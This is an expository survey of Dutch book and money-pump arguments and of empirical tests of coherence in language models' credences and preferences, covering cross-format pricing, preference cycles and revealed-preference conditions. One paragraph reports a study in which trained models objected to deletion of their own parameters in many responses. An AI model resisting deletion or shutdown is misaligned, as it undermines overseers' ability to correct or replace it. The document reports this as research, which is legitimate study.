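The order of the trades doesn't change the loss. If the bettor buys the bet on "A or B" straight after selling the bet on A, the agent asks for 50 + 10a and then pays the full $30 for the bet on B. But the bettor must adjust to the agent's prices. Whenever a was above 0, the agent would refuse a bettor who insisted on $30 for the bet on B.

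At a = 1 the loss disappears, but the credences are still 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. A tester who recorded only losses would conclude that the agent was coherent.

For values of a below 1, the size of the loss is also misleading. Let d be the agent's credence in "A or B", somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and keep the other two credences at 0.3. The same steps give a sure loss of

(1 − a)(60 − 100d).

The agent in the table, with a = 0.7 and d = 0.5, loses $3. So does an agent that ignores its existing bets (a = 0) and has credence 0.57 in "A or B", since 30 + 30 − 57 = 3. The first agent's credences miss additivity by 0.1, compared with 0.03 for the second, but it avoids most of the resulting loss by taking its existing bets into account. The loss depends on the product of an agent's incoherence and the degree to which it ignores its existing bets, so the loss alone doesn't determine either.

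A tester who asks for individual prices can tell these agents apart. The agent in the table pays $30 for the bet on B when it holds no other bets and $23 after buying the bet on A, while the other pays $30 both times. They also ask different prices, $50 and $57, for the bet on "A or B" when they hold no other bets.

A language model might instead avoid the loss by changing its probabilities, if a record of the first two purchases led it to charge $60 for the bet on "A or B". An agent with a = 1 still assigns "A or B" a probability of 0.5 and avoids the loss by paying less for the bet on B.

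The same distinction can be lost in an average. Suppose a memory file carries the record of the first purchase into the next session 70 per cent of the time, and a session with the record takes full account of it. Over many attempts the bettor gains $3 on average, but each attempt yields either $10 or nothing. If the bettor can choose sessions without the memory file, for example by switching it off, the gain is $10 every time. A test that reported only the average would understate how much such a bettor could gain.

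### The same claim in two formats

The clearest cross-session test so far is Dragonevskiy's single-author preprint from September 2026, which has not been peer reviewed. It sets prices for one claim in two formats, so the bettor exploits only disagreement between the formats.

The theoretical part generalises the earlier example, in which two authors wrote equal shares of the training text, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. Each writes in a characteristic style with frequency (1 + r)/2 and in the other's style with frequency (1 − r)/2, so r measures how reliably style indicates the author. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim probability (1 + r)/2 after the asserter's style and (1 − r)/2 after the denier's. If $1 bets on the claim are priced at these probabilities, a bettor who buys one at the lower price and sells one at the higher price gains r dollars whether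 or not the claim is true. More training data wouldn't remove this gain, because the predictor is already as accurate as it can be.

The theorem gives a guaranteed profit of r for one full bet each way, a total stake of 2. Dragonevskiy elsewhere caps the total stake at 1, which reduces the profit to r/2. When the authors use their own styles 60 per cent of the time, r is 0.2, so the arbitrage profit under this cap is 0.1.

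Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor is right to treat style as evidence about the author, and says the problem lies in how people use the model. Prices must be equal only between formats that the deployer (the person or company running the model) has declared to have the same meaning. This is sensible but concedes a good deal, because the two styles stand in for two people who disagree, as Ann and Ben do, rather than for a single believer who has contradicted itself. Their prices should match because the deployer has promised users one answer.

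Dragonevskiy measured the probabilities that three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and SmolLM3, all small models, gave to affirmative answers. The questions came in groups linked by simple logical rules, such as a claim and its negation or a claim and its paraphrase. Every model's median profit within a single format was below 0.05, which was the condition Dragonevskiy had set before the test for abandoning the research programme as pointless.

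| Model | Median profit within one format | Mean profit across two formats | Claims with a cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 8% |

Dragonevskiy chose the cross-format analysis after seeing the results, so its figures are weaker evidence than the medians, but they are still large. A profit of 0.151 per unit staked means the smallest model's prices for the same claim differed by about 0.30 on average, and even the 7-billion-parameter model's differed by about 0.13.

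These gaps have more than one possible cause. One format was a yes-or-no question in Russian and the other a true-or-false question in English, so both the language and the form of answer differed. The method of reading probabilities was also fragile and may account for some of the gaps. Dragonevskiy discarded the entire first run because a Cyrillic answer option had been confused with the start of the Russian word for "true", and dropped a third format because its answers barely correlated with those in the other two.

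The low medians are also misleading. A model that answers "yes" with complete confidence to everything gives a claim and its paraphrase the same probability, and breaks no rule about conjunctions or chains of comparisons. It is inconsistent only on negations, because it says "yes" to both a claim and its negation. For the smallest model, the median profit on negations alone was 0.472 in the Russian format, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of bets. The median over all the groups was 0.024 because the other patterns outnumbered the negations.

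Overconfidence also helps explain the 7-billion-parameter model's tiny median, since the model was almost certain of most of its answers. When Dragonevskiy measured confidence, SmolLM3 was much more confident about real facts than about fictional ones, as one would hope. So within the same family of models, a falling arbitrage profit may only mean that larger models hedge less.

The 7-billion-parameter model's errors also cluster by subject. The median profit was zero on pairs of bets about capital cities and people's ages, but 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers, which means that the model often gave nearly certain answers that contradicted each other. It seems to give a definite answer each time, and the answer depends on how the question is put, whereas an honest person who didn't know which of two rivers was longer would say so in either language.

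### The model, the session or the deployed system

Whether to blame one agent for such contradictions depends on what the agent is. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review proposals about which part of a language model, if any, might have a mind, and allow that the answer may vary with the purpose. Hardware is an unpromising candidate here because one conversation may run on servers in several cities and one chip may handle many conversations. The remaining candidates are the model, the session and the wider system that a company deploys.

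The case for treating the model as the agent is that training shapes its weights, which are the same in every session. Its sessions would then be like moments in the life of a forgetful person, and a Dutch book spread over them would count against it. But David Chalmers objects that a model is an abstract function, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves very differently in different contexts. Something that never changes can't acquire a bet. A user could also tell one session to play an optimist and another to play a pessimist, then trade between them at a profit that reflects only the user's instructions.

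Treating the bettor more narrowly, as the model in a fixed role, avoids the problem of the optimist and the pessimist. One view that Beckmann and Butlin take seriously identifies the individual with a persona of the model. On this view, the separate-session results for GPT-OSS-120B count as evidence against one agent, because the instructions always cast the model as a forecaster. It is less clear whether the role stays the same when the language changes from Russian to English. Choosing the model as the unit also doesn't settle whether it must be coherent. *Are language models rational?* concludes that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others.

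The case for treating each session as a separate bettor rests on how information moves inside a model. As the model processes each word, it stores intermediate results that it uses when processing later words. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a prediction at the 101st position draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions. No such links run between sessions. Buying the bet on A can therefore affect the price of the bet on B in the same conversation, but not in another unless software passes the record along.

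If the session is the agent, a Dutch book spread over three sessions is no more evidence of incoherence than the one against Ann and Ben. A tester would have to find the whole book within a single session, where GPT-OSS-120B gave almost coherent answers. The separate-session results would still show that each session was disposed to give any one of three prices, depending on which question came first, and that those prices didn't fit together. But this is weaker evidence of incoherence than if one session had actually given all three.

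Jonathan Birch argues that even a single session contains no lasting individual, because only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of processing to the next. If he were right, bets on A and on B would have different makers even in the same conversation, and no book of several bets could count against anyone. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored results carry much more from step to step than the transcript could. That seems to be enough reason to treat the bets in one conversation as connected, whatever it shows about minds.

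The deployed system includes the model, its memory, its tools and any accounts it can spend from. This system is the natural unit for anyone worried about money. If three sessions trade from one account at $30, $30 and $50, the account loses $10 in every state. If three users trade at the same prices with their own money, like the unconnected users whom Andrews and Sarkar imitated, the bettor on the other side still gains $10, but no single user is sure to lose. The model gives the same answers in both cases, so whether anyone is sure to lose depends only on whose money is at stake.

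For the same reason, a loss to the account doesn't show that anything is wrong with anyone's credences. A firm that employed Ann and Ben as traders would lose $20 on their bets about rain. It would have good reason to make them compare prices, but not to accuse either of incoherence.

Developers can influence which of these units a model treats as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained versions of five models on different definitions of "you". One version learned that it was its weights, and another that it was its weights together with the tools, access and memory through which it acts. The version with the wider definition objected to the deletion of its parameters in 19 to 70 per cent of responses, less often than the weights version in four of the five models. This shows that such training affects what models say about deletion, but not that a session would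 take account of bets placed in other sessions. A self-description would also not give the session a record of those bets.

A deployer who wants to prevent the loss can use either kind of protection that Rabinowicz distinguishes. One is to unify the decisions, for example with a shared ledger that every session consults before it trades. The other is to leave the sessions separate and make their prices agree. Software can do this by changing a model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, but this doesn't always make them more accurate. When Dragonevskiy tried it, accuracy rose from 53 to 61 per cent on pairs involving a negation but fell from 50 to 47 per cent on pairs that asked the same thing in two ways.

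Training worked better. In ten runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a penalty based on a bettor's profit reduced the mean cross-format profit to 0.041, compared with 0.116 for runs trained only on the task. Rewarding calibration without the penalty left it at 0.137. The penalised models were about as accurate on new facts as the others, at 85 per cent against 83. A profit of 0.041 corresponds to an average price gap of about 8 cents on a $1 bet, so a bettor with access to both formats could still make money.

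## What money pumps expose

In a money pump, a trader takes money from an agent without making any bets, through a series of exchanges, each of which the agent welcomes. In the usual pump, the agent is certain to receive what it trades for, so it isn't obvious that the pump can reveal anything about the agent's credences. Writers on AI nevertheless often treat money pumps and Dutch books as the same kind of failure.

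### Three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells a story from 1955 about a dean and a job candidate. The dean has three contracts on his desk: a full professorship at $5,000 a year, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate will give up $500 for the next rank, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But a $1,000 difference matters more to him than prestige, so he prefers assistant to full. He starts with the full professorship and will pay $20 to exchange his contract for one he prefers.

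| Exchange | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Full | Assistant | $20 |
| Second | Assistant | Associate | $40 |
| Third | Associate | Full | $60 |

The candidate has paid $60 for the contract he started with, and the dean can begin again.

The dean can't pump someone who gives each contract a fixed dollar value and, like the agent that refuses the second bet, never pays more for a trade than it adds to the value of her holdings. A full round of trades adds nothing to that value, so she can't lose money on it. The candidate's preferences are cyclic, so no fixed values fit his choices.

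### Contracts and bets

The story involves no uncertainty. The candidate could have coherent credences about the election, such as 0.3 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in "A or B", and price his bets accordingly. No bettor could then guarantee a profit from him, but the dean could still pump him.

A colleague has the running example's credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. She values the full, associate and assistant contracts at $300, $200 and $100, and these values don't depend on the election. The dean can't pump her, although a bettor can make a Dutch book against her if she considers each bet alone.

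| | Dean's pump | Bets on the election |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate: coherent credences, cyclic preferences | Loses $60 a round | No sure loss |
| Colleague: incoherent credences, transitive preferences between contracts | No loss | Loses $10 if she judges each bet alone |

A money pump can therefore reveal incoherent credences only if the goods traded are bets rather than sure outcomes. The Dutch book in the running example is such a pump, because it leaves the agent with no net bets and $10 less. Gustafsson accordingly counts Dutch book arguments as money-pump arguments about credences. But calling the book a pump doesn't remove its difficulties. The agent may still refuse the second bet, and the agent's prices may still reflect its utilities.

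### An agent that looks ahead

Schick thought that an agent aware of its past trades could stop trading. By the third offer, the candidate may remember that he once had the full professorship without paying for it. An exchange that looks attractive by itself may look foolish once he sees that it would only return him to where he began.

He can also avoid the loss by thinking ahead. If he knows all three offers in advance, he can predict that at the third he would buy back the full professorship, because he prefers it to the associate professorship. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with the full professorship and another $40 poorer. He would rather keep the assistant professorship, so he refuses the second offer and the pump stops. He has paid only $20, for a contract he prefers to his original one.

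Gustafsson accepts that the standard pump fails against someone with this kind of foresight. Like Rabinowicz, he also excuses losses to a better-informed trader. He therefore relies on a different pump, which he and Rabinowicz published in 2020. In it, the dean announces all the offers before the candidate decides anything, and the payment comes first.

| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If he refuses |
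|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to end the negotiation | Keeps the full professorship, $20 poorer | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2. Exchange full for associate | Has the associate professorship | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3. Exchange full for assistant | Has the assistant professorship | Keeps the full professorship at no cost |

The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer. He would accept offer 3, because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. Refusing offer 2 would therefore leave him with the assistant professorship, and he prefers associate to assistant, so he would accept offer 2. Refusing offer 1 would then leave him with the associate professorship. He prefers the full professorship even at a cost of $20, so he accepts offer 1 and pays. He could have kept the same contract for free by refusing all three offers.

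In this case, he pays because of his foresight. The design also avoids a common objection to backward reasoning, that people who have already made an irrational choice have no reason to trust themselves to choose rationally later. Because the recommended choice ends the negotiation at once, the argument needs to assume only that the candidate stays rational, and trusts himself to do so, as long as he has made no irrational choice. If a small bonus, such as a penny, would not change his preferences, Gustafsson can extend the series until the candidate pays more than a million dollars.

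Someone might defend the candidate as Levi defended the woman who lost bets over two days, by arguing that he can't make his later self refuse offers 2 and 3, so paying $20 is the best he can do now. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given the candidate's preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves because they prevent the candidate from getting the free outcome.

### Sticking to a plan

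The candidate could choose resolutely, deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and then refusing them. Whether this rescues cyclic preferences depends on what happens when he reaches offer 3 and still prefers the assistant professorship.

An agent with cyclic preferences might change them to fit the plan. Gustafsson replies that someone who has to give up cyclic preferences to escape the pump has conceded the argument.

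He might instead think it worse to pay $20 for a contract he could have kept for nothing than to pay $20 for the same contract in other circumstances. Schick made a suggestion of this kind. Gustafsson objects that if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, any series of choices can be made to look consistent. He would treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and he thinks it does in this case. This is his least convincing reply, because many people resent paying for something they could have had for nothing, and it is hard to see why rationality should forbid that.

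Finally, the candidate might keep his preferences but act against them at offer 3. This violates what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that which choices are rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

This principle separates Schick's objection to pumps from his objection to Dutch books. An agent that refuses the bet on B because it already holds the bet on A obeys the principle, since the bet on A affects how much money the agent will end up with. But the candidate's earlier refusals don't affect any outcome still open to him. Someone who accepts the principle can therefore reject resolute choice and still think that the value of a bet depends on the agent's other bets.

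Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule that people avoid, if they can, any option that might lead, through later choices they regard as permissible, to a result they wouldn't have picked from the full list at the start. The candidate would then refuse to pay the $20. Gustafsson thinks the backward reasoning still shows that this refusal is irrational. Ahmed answers that people who follow the rule avoid exploitation, but Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational. Ahmed's answer is the relevant one for an engineer who wants to know whether a trained system will lose money.

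### Preferences with gaps

The difference between what rationality requires and what an agent will do also matters to an argument in AI safety. The argument is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid strategies that are sure to leave them worse off, so they will behave as if they maximised expected utility. It relies on supposed "coherence theorems", which would show that any agent that does not behave this way is open to such losses.

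The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to avoidable losses. The best-known candidate, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, shows that an agent's preferences between lotteries fit some expected-utility function if and only if they satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. It doesn't mention losses or exploitation. The Dutch book theorem does, but Thornley points out that it constrains credences, not preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to connect the axioms with losses, but they rely on assumptions about how agents choose, which someone can deny.

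Thornley focuses on completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. So if she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has a preferential gap, which means her preferences are incomplete.

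A trader can try to exploit this gap by offering her two exchanges. She starts with the egg and a dollar and exchanges them for the album, which she doesn't consider worse. Then she exchanges the album for the egg alone, which she also doesn't consider worse. She has lost a dollar, but her preferences didn't require her to make either exchange, whereas the candidate prefers to pay at every step.

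She can protect herself by never choosing an option that she considers strictly worse than one she turned down earlier. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she won't accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can reason backwards. In this example, the policy could cause a conflict only if she preferred the egg alone to the album. But then she would also prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, and with foresight she would have refused the first exchange.

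The policy doesn't help the candidate, whose strict preferences are cyclic. But it matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his arguments for independence and continuity assume completeness and transitivity.

One answer to Thornley uses Decision-Tree Separability. When she chooses between the album and the egg without the dollar, the egg with the dollar is no longer available, so the principle implies that it shouldn't affect her choice. The principle is less persuasive here than in the candidate's case because she has no preference between the two remaining options, so choosing based on her history doesn't frustrate any preference. Even if rationality required obeying the principle, Thornley could still deny that trained systems will obey it.

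Another answer is that an agent can miss out on things it values because of gaps in its preferences, so it may have a reason to close them. Suppose a charity's purchasing agent cares about medicine and schoolbooks, and prefers one outcome to another only if it contains more of one and no less of the other. A coin toss decides which offer the agent will receive. After heads, it can give up one unit of medicine for three of books, and after tails, one unit of books for three of medicine. The agent doesn't prefer either trade to refusing when it considers them separately, so it may refuse both. But a plan to accept whichever offer comes up has an expected gain of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 unit of each. If the agent judges plans by expected amounts, it should adopt this plan, and it will then act as if it had an exchange rate between medicine and books. This gives it a good reason to trade in this case,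 but doesn't commit it to using the same rate next time.

Thornley's policy also depends on memory. A language model that gives up the egg and the dollar in one session may accept the egg alone in another. The model can follow the policy within each session and still lose a dollar from the account the sessions share.

### Cycles in separate answers

Researchers have looked for cycles in language models' preferences mainly by asking many separate questions. They ask whether a model prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, and check whether the answers fit one ranking. If the answers don't, researchers can infer from them a money pump that would exploit those preferences. To carry it out, they would have to offer the trades to an agent that could see what it held and what it had paid.

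*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* used gambles that psychologists had designed to produce cyclic preferences in people. In one set, the first gamble gives a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and the last an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step between them adds 1/24 to the chance and takes 25 cents from the prize. People who compare prizes when the chances are close, and chances when they are far apart, will prefer each gamble to the next but prefer the last to the first. The question gives the chances, so a cycle here would not be evidence of incoherent credences.

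The study put every ordered pair from five such sets to ten Llama models, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 independent trials. It applied two standards of transitivity, because the models' answers varied. Under the majority standard, if a model usually chooses a over b and b over c, it must choose a over c at least half the time. The other standard asks whether the answers could come from drawing a transitive ranking at random for each question. For three options, this requires

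P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1.

Each standard had 300 tests. The study found substantial evidence of failure in ten tests of the random-ranking standard and one of the majority standard. Seven of these eleven came from a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Of the two standards, only the majority standard detects the cycle that would let a trader pump a model that always gives its most likely answer. In Goldstein's example, the probabilities are 0.6 for a over b, 0.6 for b over c and 0.4 for a over c. They satisfy the inequality, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, but such a model would choose a over b, b over c and c over a. Conversely, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 violate the inequality, but the most likely answers are transitive. Only one of the 300 tests of the majority standard showed a clear failure.

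The models had to answer with a single token, so the test couldn't detect gaps in their preferences. Without this restriction, a base version of Llama 3 wrote that it chose the first gamble, then that it chose the second, then that it chose neither.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on imaginary investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. Each question went to an isolated session and required a one-letter answer. They asked every question in both orders and combined the results to cancel any preference for an option's position. When a model preferred a to b and b to c, they checked whether it also preferred a to c. Four models passed every time. The lowest score in their table is 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, so about one in seven of its scored triads formed a cycle. (Their text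 gives the lowest score as 0.957.) They inferred this model's preferences from sampled answers, so some of its cycles may have arisen by chance among portfolios it valued almost equally.

A trader could, however, choose the order of the options and add others. When the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured whichever was in one particular position. Adding a third portfolio, worse than both, also changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. On a scale where 1 means that the extra option made no difference, the scores ran from 0.122 to 0.920. Buchanan and Foster think that these effects change choices only when a model is nearly indifferent. In those cases a trader could charge very little for each exchange, but might be able to repeat it many times.

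### A dispute about larger models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They varied the order of the options, sampled each answer independently and then checked random sets of three outcomes for cycles. Cycles were rarer in larger models, and occurred in less than 1 per cent of sets for the largest. Random answers would produce cycles in 25 per cent of sets, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three questions are cyclic.

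This is strong evidence that the larger models' answers had some order. But that order offers little protection against a trader, who needs only one cycle and can search for it. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500. If even one in a thousand formed a cycle, the trader would have about 20,000 pumps.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for cycles where they seemed more likely. They took outcomes from the same list and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder for each outcome. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and another model. They then had the model being tested choose between each step and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers an outcome to some statement should prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same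 statement at least as often. The seven comparisons between a ladder and a statement passed the main test only if the model never chose a higher step less often than a lower one.

The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent, even though the models chose the better of two steps about 97 per cent of the time when Ajayi and colleagues had them compare the two directly. Larger models didn't always do better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1 per cent. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.6 and 74.3 per cent, but it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's rate from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

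A failure on this test isn't always a cycle. Suppose a model chooses the fourth step over a statement 90 per cent of the time and the fifth step over the same statement 85 per cent. It fails, but its usual choices are transitive because it usually chooses either step over the statement. In a cycle, it would usually choose the fifth step over the fourth, the fourth over the statement, and the statement over the fifth. Ajayi and colleagues say the models tended to choose one way nearly every time, so some failures were probably cycles, but the failure rate of 40.5 per cent doesn't show how many.

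A model can also pass if its choices don't depend on the steps of the ladder, because its win rate then stays constant instead of falling. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but also the smallest share of comparisons in which its choices clearly tracked the steps, 58 per cent. Its high pass rate may therefore be partly due to indifference between steps.

The two sets of results are compatible. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list will often differ greatly in appeal, which makes them easy to rank. Neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only a little, and small differences are known to cause cyclic preferences in people. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she takes the healthier cup in each pair. But she can tell three lumps from one, and she prefers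 three. Mazeika and colleagues have good evidence for a broad ordering that improves with scale, while Ajayi and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee consistency in finer comparisons.

None of these four experiments ran a money pump. The models chose between options, but they didn't hold anything, pay for anything or receive a further offer that depended on an earlier trade.

Two other studies concern exploitation or the axioms behind it. *Revealed Rationality* reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed Dutch books from models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their cyclic rankings, and found both kinds of incoherence directly exploitable. A pump constructed from a ranking shows which trades would exploit it, but not that a model would actually pay at each step. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out tests of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. According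 to *Revealed Rationality*, Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of these axioms, though models that spent more tokens on reasoning complied much better.

### Inferred, refused and completed pumps

An inferred pump shows that no single stable ranking fits all the answers. Economists make the same kind of inference from purchase records. Suppose a shopper buys one bag of rice when it costs $2 and two bags the next day when it costs $3, for a total of $8. A trader could buy two bags on the first day and one on the second for $7, supply her at the market price on both days and keep $1. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) relies on the general result that such records allow no money pump if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits every purchase, where the shopper maximises the utility of the goods minus their cost. But the function has to be the same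 on both days. If the shopper had guests on the second day, her purchases would not be irrational, even though they allow a pump.

Two sessions of a language model may likewise differ in something that affects the answer. They may also differ by chance, and a trader who can start new sessions can exploit this without any cycle in the model's preferences. Suppose a model prefers one contract to another 90 per cent of the time, and a $1 fee doesn't change this. The trader charges $1 to swap the contract it usually prefers for the other one, and repeats the offer in new sessions until one accepts. This takes ten attempts on average. Swapping back for another $1 takes about 1.1 attempts. If the sessions share an account, the trader makes $2 in about 11 sessions, although the model's usual preference never changes.

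A model's answers to questions may also differ from the trades it would make. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that models' preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave but did not consistently predict how well they performed tasks. On a question-answering test, two models were slightly more accurate about things they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no significant relationship. Inferring a money pump from a questionnaire therefore requires further evidence that the model would trade as it answered.

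A model that sees the trades and refuses one avoids the loss on that occasion, but its refusal doesn't show that its preferences are transitive. The model may have looked ahead, remembered what it gave up, recognised a famous puzzle or disliked paying fees of any kind. A researcher can check by asking for the same three preferences in new sessions, without mentioning trades. If the answers still form a cycle, the model avoided the loss by keeping track of its trades, much as the agent in the running example does when it refuses the second bet.

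*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test that comes closer to this. The researcher has a model choose between pairs of resources in a problem with a clear goal, finds every cycle in its choices, and asks whether it wants to change its preferences to remove each one. A model that agrees has rejected the cycle after the researcher pointed it out, but it might not notice the same cycle during a series of trades.

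A completed pump is stronger evidence, especially if the model was shown all the offers in advance and its balance throughout. It shows that the model's way of choosing led it to pay for something it could have kept for free. If the model wasn't shown the later offers, the loss may only reflect the trader's extra information. Even with full information, the model may have paid because it tends to accept whatever a user proposes, or because the money in the prompt had no effect on its choices. The researcher can test the first explanation by reversing the offers. A model that pays $20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant one, and in another session pays $20 for the opposite exchange, is probably accepting whatever is proposed. If it pays in one direction round the cycle and refuses in the other, cyclic preferences are a better explanation.

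These results don't bear on credences as long as the trades involve sure outcomes. If the researcher replaces the contracts with bets on uncertain events, a completed pump could come from incoherent credences or from cyclic preferences between gambles. Tversky's gambles show how an agent can have such preferences even when it knows and accepts every probability.

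## Tests of belief and utility together

A model with coherent credences and transitive preferences may still combine belief and utility badly. Savage's theorem covers both, but it assumes more preferences than any tester could observe. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) proves a counterpart for a finite list of purchases. It gives the exact conditions under which one set of credences and one utility function can account for everything an agent bought.

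### Two purchases that don't fit together

Echenique and Saito consider an agent who spends a budget on claims, each of which pays a fixed sum if a particular state occurs. They assume that the agent's utility function is concave, which means that each further dollar is worth no more than the one before. Echenique (2019) explains in *New developments in revealed preference theory* that if such an agent chooses to have more money in one state than in another, the agent must either think that state more likely or pay a lower price for claims on it.

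Suppose a tester gives an agent six tokens to spend on claims about tomorrow's weather. A rain claim pays $100 if it rains, a dry claim pays $100 if it doesn't, and leftover tokens are worthless. The tester makes this offer twice at different prices, in separate accounts and with the same evidence about the weather.

| | Unequal prices | Equal prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a rain claim | 2 tokens | 1 token |
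| Price of a dry claim | 1 token | 1 token |
| Claims bought | 2.2 rain, 1.6 dry | 2.5 rain, 3.5 dry |
| Payoff if it rains | $220 | $250 |
| Payoff if it stays dry | $160 | $350 |

Write r for the agent's credence in rain, d for its credence in a dry day, and u′(x) for the worth of an extra dollar to an agent that has x dollars. If a purchase is the best available, the last token spent on each kind of claim adds the same expected utility. Otherwise the agent could do better by moving tokens from one kind to the other. At the unequal prices, this means that r × u′(220)/2 = d × u′(160), or

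r/d = 2 × u′(160)/u′(220).

An extra dollar is worth at least as much to someone with $160 as to someone with $220, so r is at least twice d. At the equal prices, the same reasoning gives

r/d = u′(350)/u′(250),

which is at most 1. The agent's credence in rain would have to be at least 2/3 for one purchase and at most 1/2 for the other. No concave utility function that is the same in both states can reconcile them.

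The general condition extends this to any number of states and purchases. The tester lists pairs of payoffs with the larger one on the left. Each state and each purchase must appear as often on the left as on the right, so that the unknown credences and the unknown worth of a token cancel out. The agent passes if, in every such list, the ratios of the corresponding prices multiply to no more than 1. Here the pairs are $220 in rain with $160 in the dry, and $350 in the dry with $250 in rain. The price ratios are 2/1 and 1/1, which multiply to 2, so the agent fails.

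A range of credences wouldn't help. An agent with a range might judge each option by its lowest expected utility over that range, as Elga's agent did. It would then judge the $220 and $160 by its lowest credence in rain, which would have to be at least 2/3. It would judge the $250 and $350 by its highest, which would have to be at most 1/2. Echenique and Saito prove that judging options this way never makes a difference with two states and two purchases, although it can with more.

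### What a failure leaves open

The agent's credence in rain may have changed between the purchases, but at least two other explanations fit the figures.

| What differs | At unequal prices | At equal prices |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Worth of an extra dollar | 2 in rain, 1 in the dry | 0.8 in rain, 0.8 in the dry |
| Bets already held | Pay $280 if dry | Pay $100 if it rains |

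In the top row, the agent's utility is the logarithm of its payoff. An agent with this utility spends a share of its budget on each state equal to its credence in that state. The agent spent 4.4 of its 6 tokens on rain claims at the unequal prices and 2.5 at the equal ones.

The agent in the middle row has credence 0.5 in rain throughout. She is a street vendor who earns nothing on wet days and needs about $230 for rent, so an extra dollar in the rain matters much more when she has $220 than when she has $250. An extra dollar is worth less in each state as her payoff rises, but its value falls differently in the two states. Echenique and Saito's condition rules out this kind of state-dependent utility by assumption.

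The agent in the bottom row also has credence 0.5, and its utility is the logarithm of its total payoff, whether or not it rains. It fails because the tester assumed that it would judge each purchase without considering its other bets. With those bets included, the purchase at unequal prices leaves it with $220 if it rains and $440 if it stays dry, which is the best it can do when rain claims cost twice as much. The purchase at equal prices leaves it with $350 either way.

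Echenique and Saito suggest choosing prices and budgets that help to locate the source of a failure. With two states and two purchases, their condition splits into two requirements. The first compares payoffs in the same state, and every agent with a concave utility function for each state meets it, even if the functions differ. The second compares payoffs in different states, and it follows from having a single set of credences and the same utility function in every state. The weather purchases violate only the second requirement, which rules out some explanations but doesn't distinguish the vendor from someone whose credence changed.

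Some failures have a more basic cause. Suppose the agent had bought 1.5 rain claims and 2.5 dry claims at the equal prices. The argument about credences would have gone through as before. But those claims would have cost 5.5 tokens at the unequal prices, where the agent spent 6, and the claims it did buy at the unequal prices would have cost 3.8 tokens at the equal prices, where it spent 4. Each time, the agent would have chosen one set of claims when it could have bought the other for fewer tokens. No utility function that values more money fits such choices, so a tester would have no reason to blame the credences in particular.

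In other cases, the credences may be fine but the agent may combine them with utility in an unusual way. In an example from Echenique and Saito, an agent with six tokens buys two claims on each of two states when claims on one state cost twice as much as claims on the other. With eight tokens and equal prices, it spends everything on claims on the state that was cheaper before. No combination of credences and a concave utility function fits both choices. But an agent with credence 0.5 in each state could make them if it became much more willing to take risks as its budget grew.

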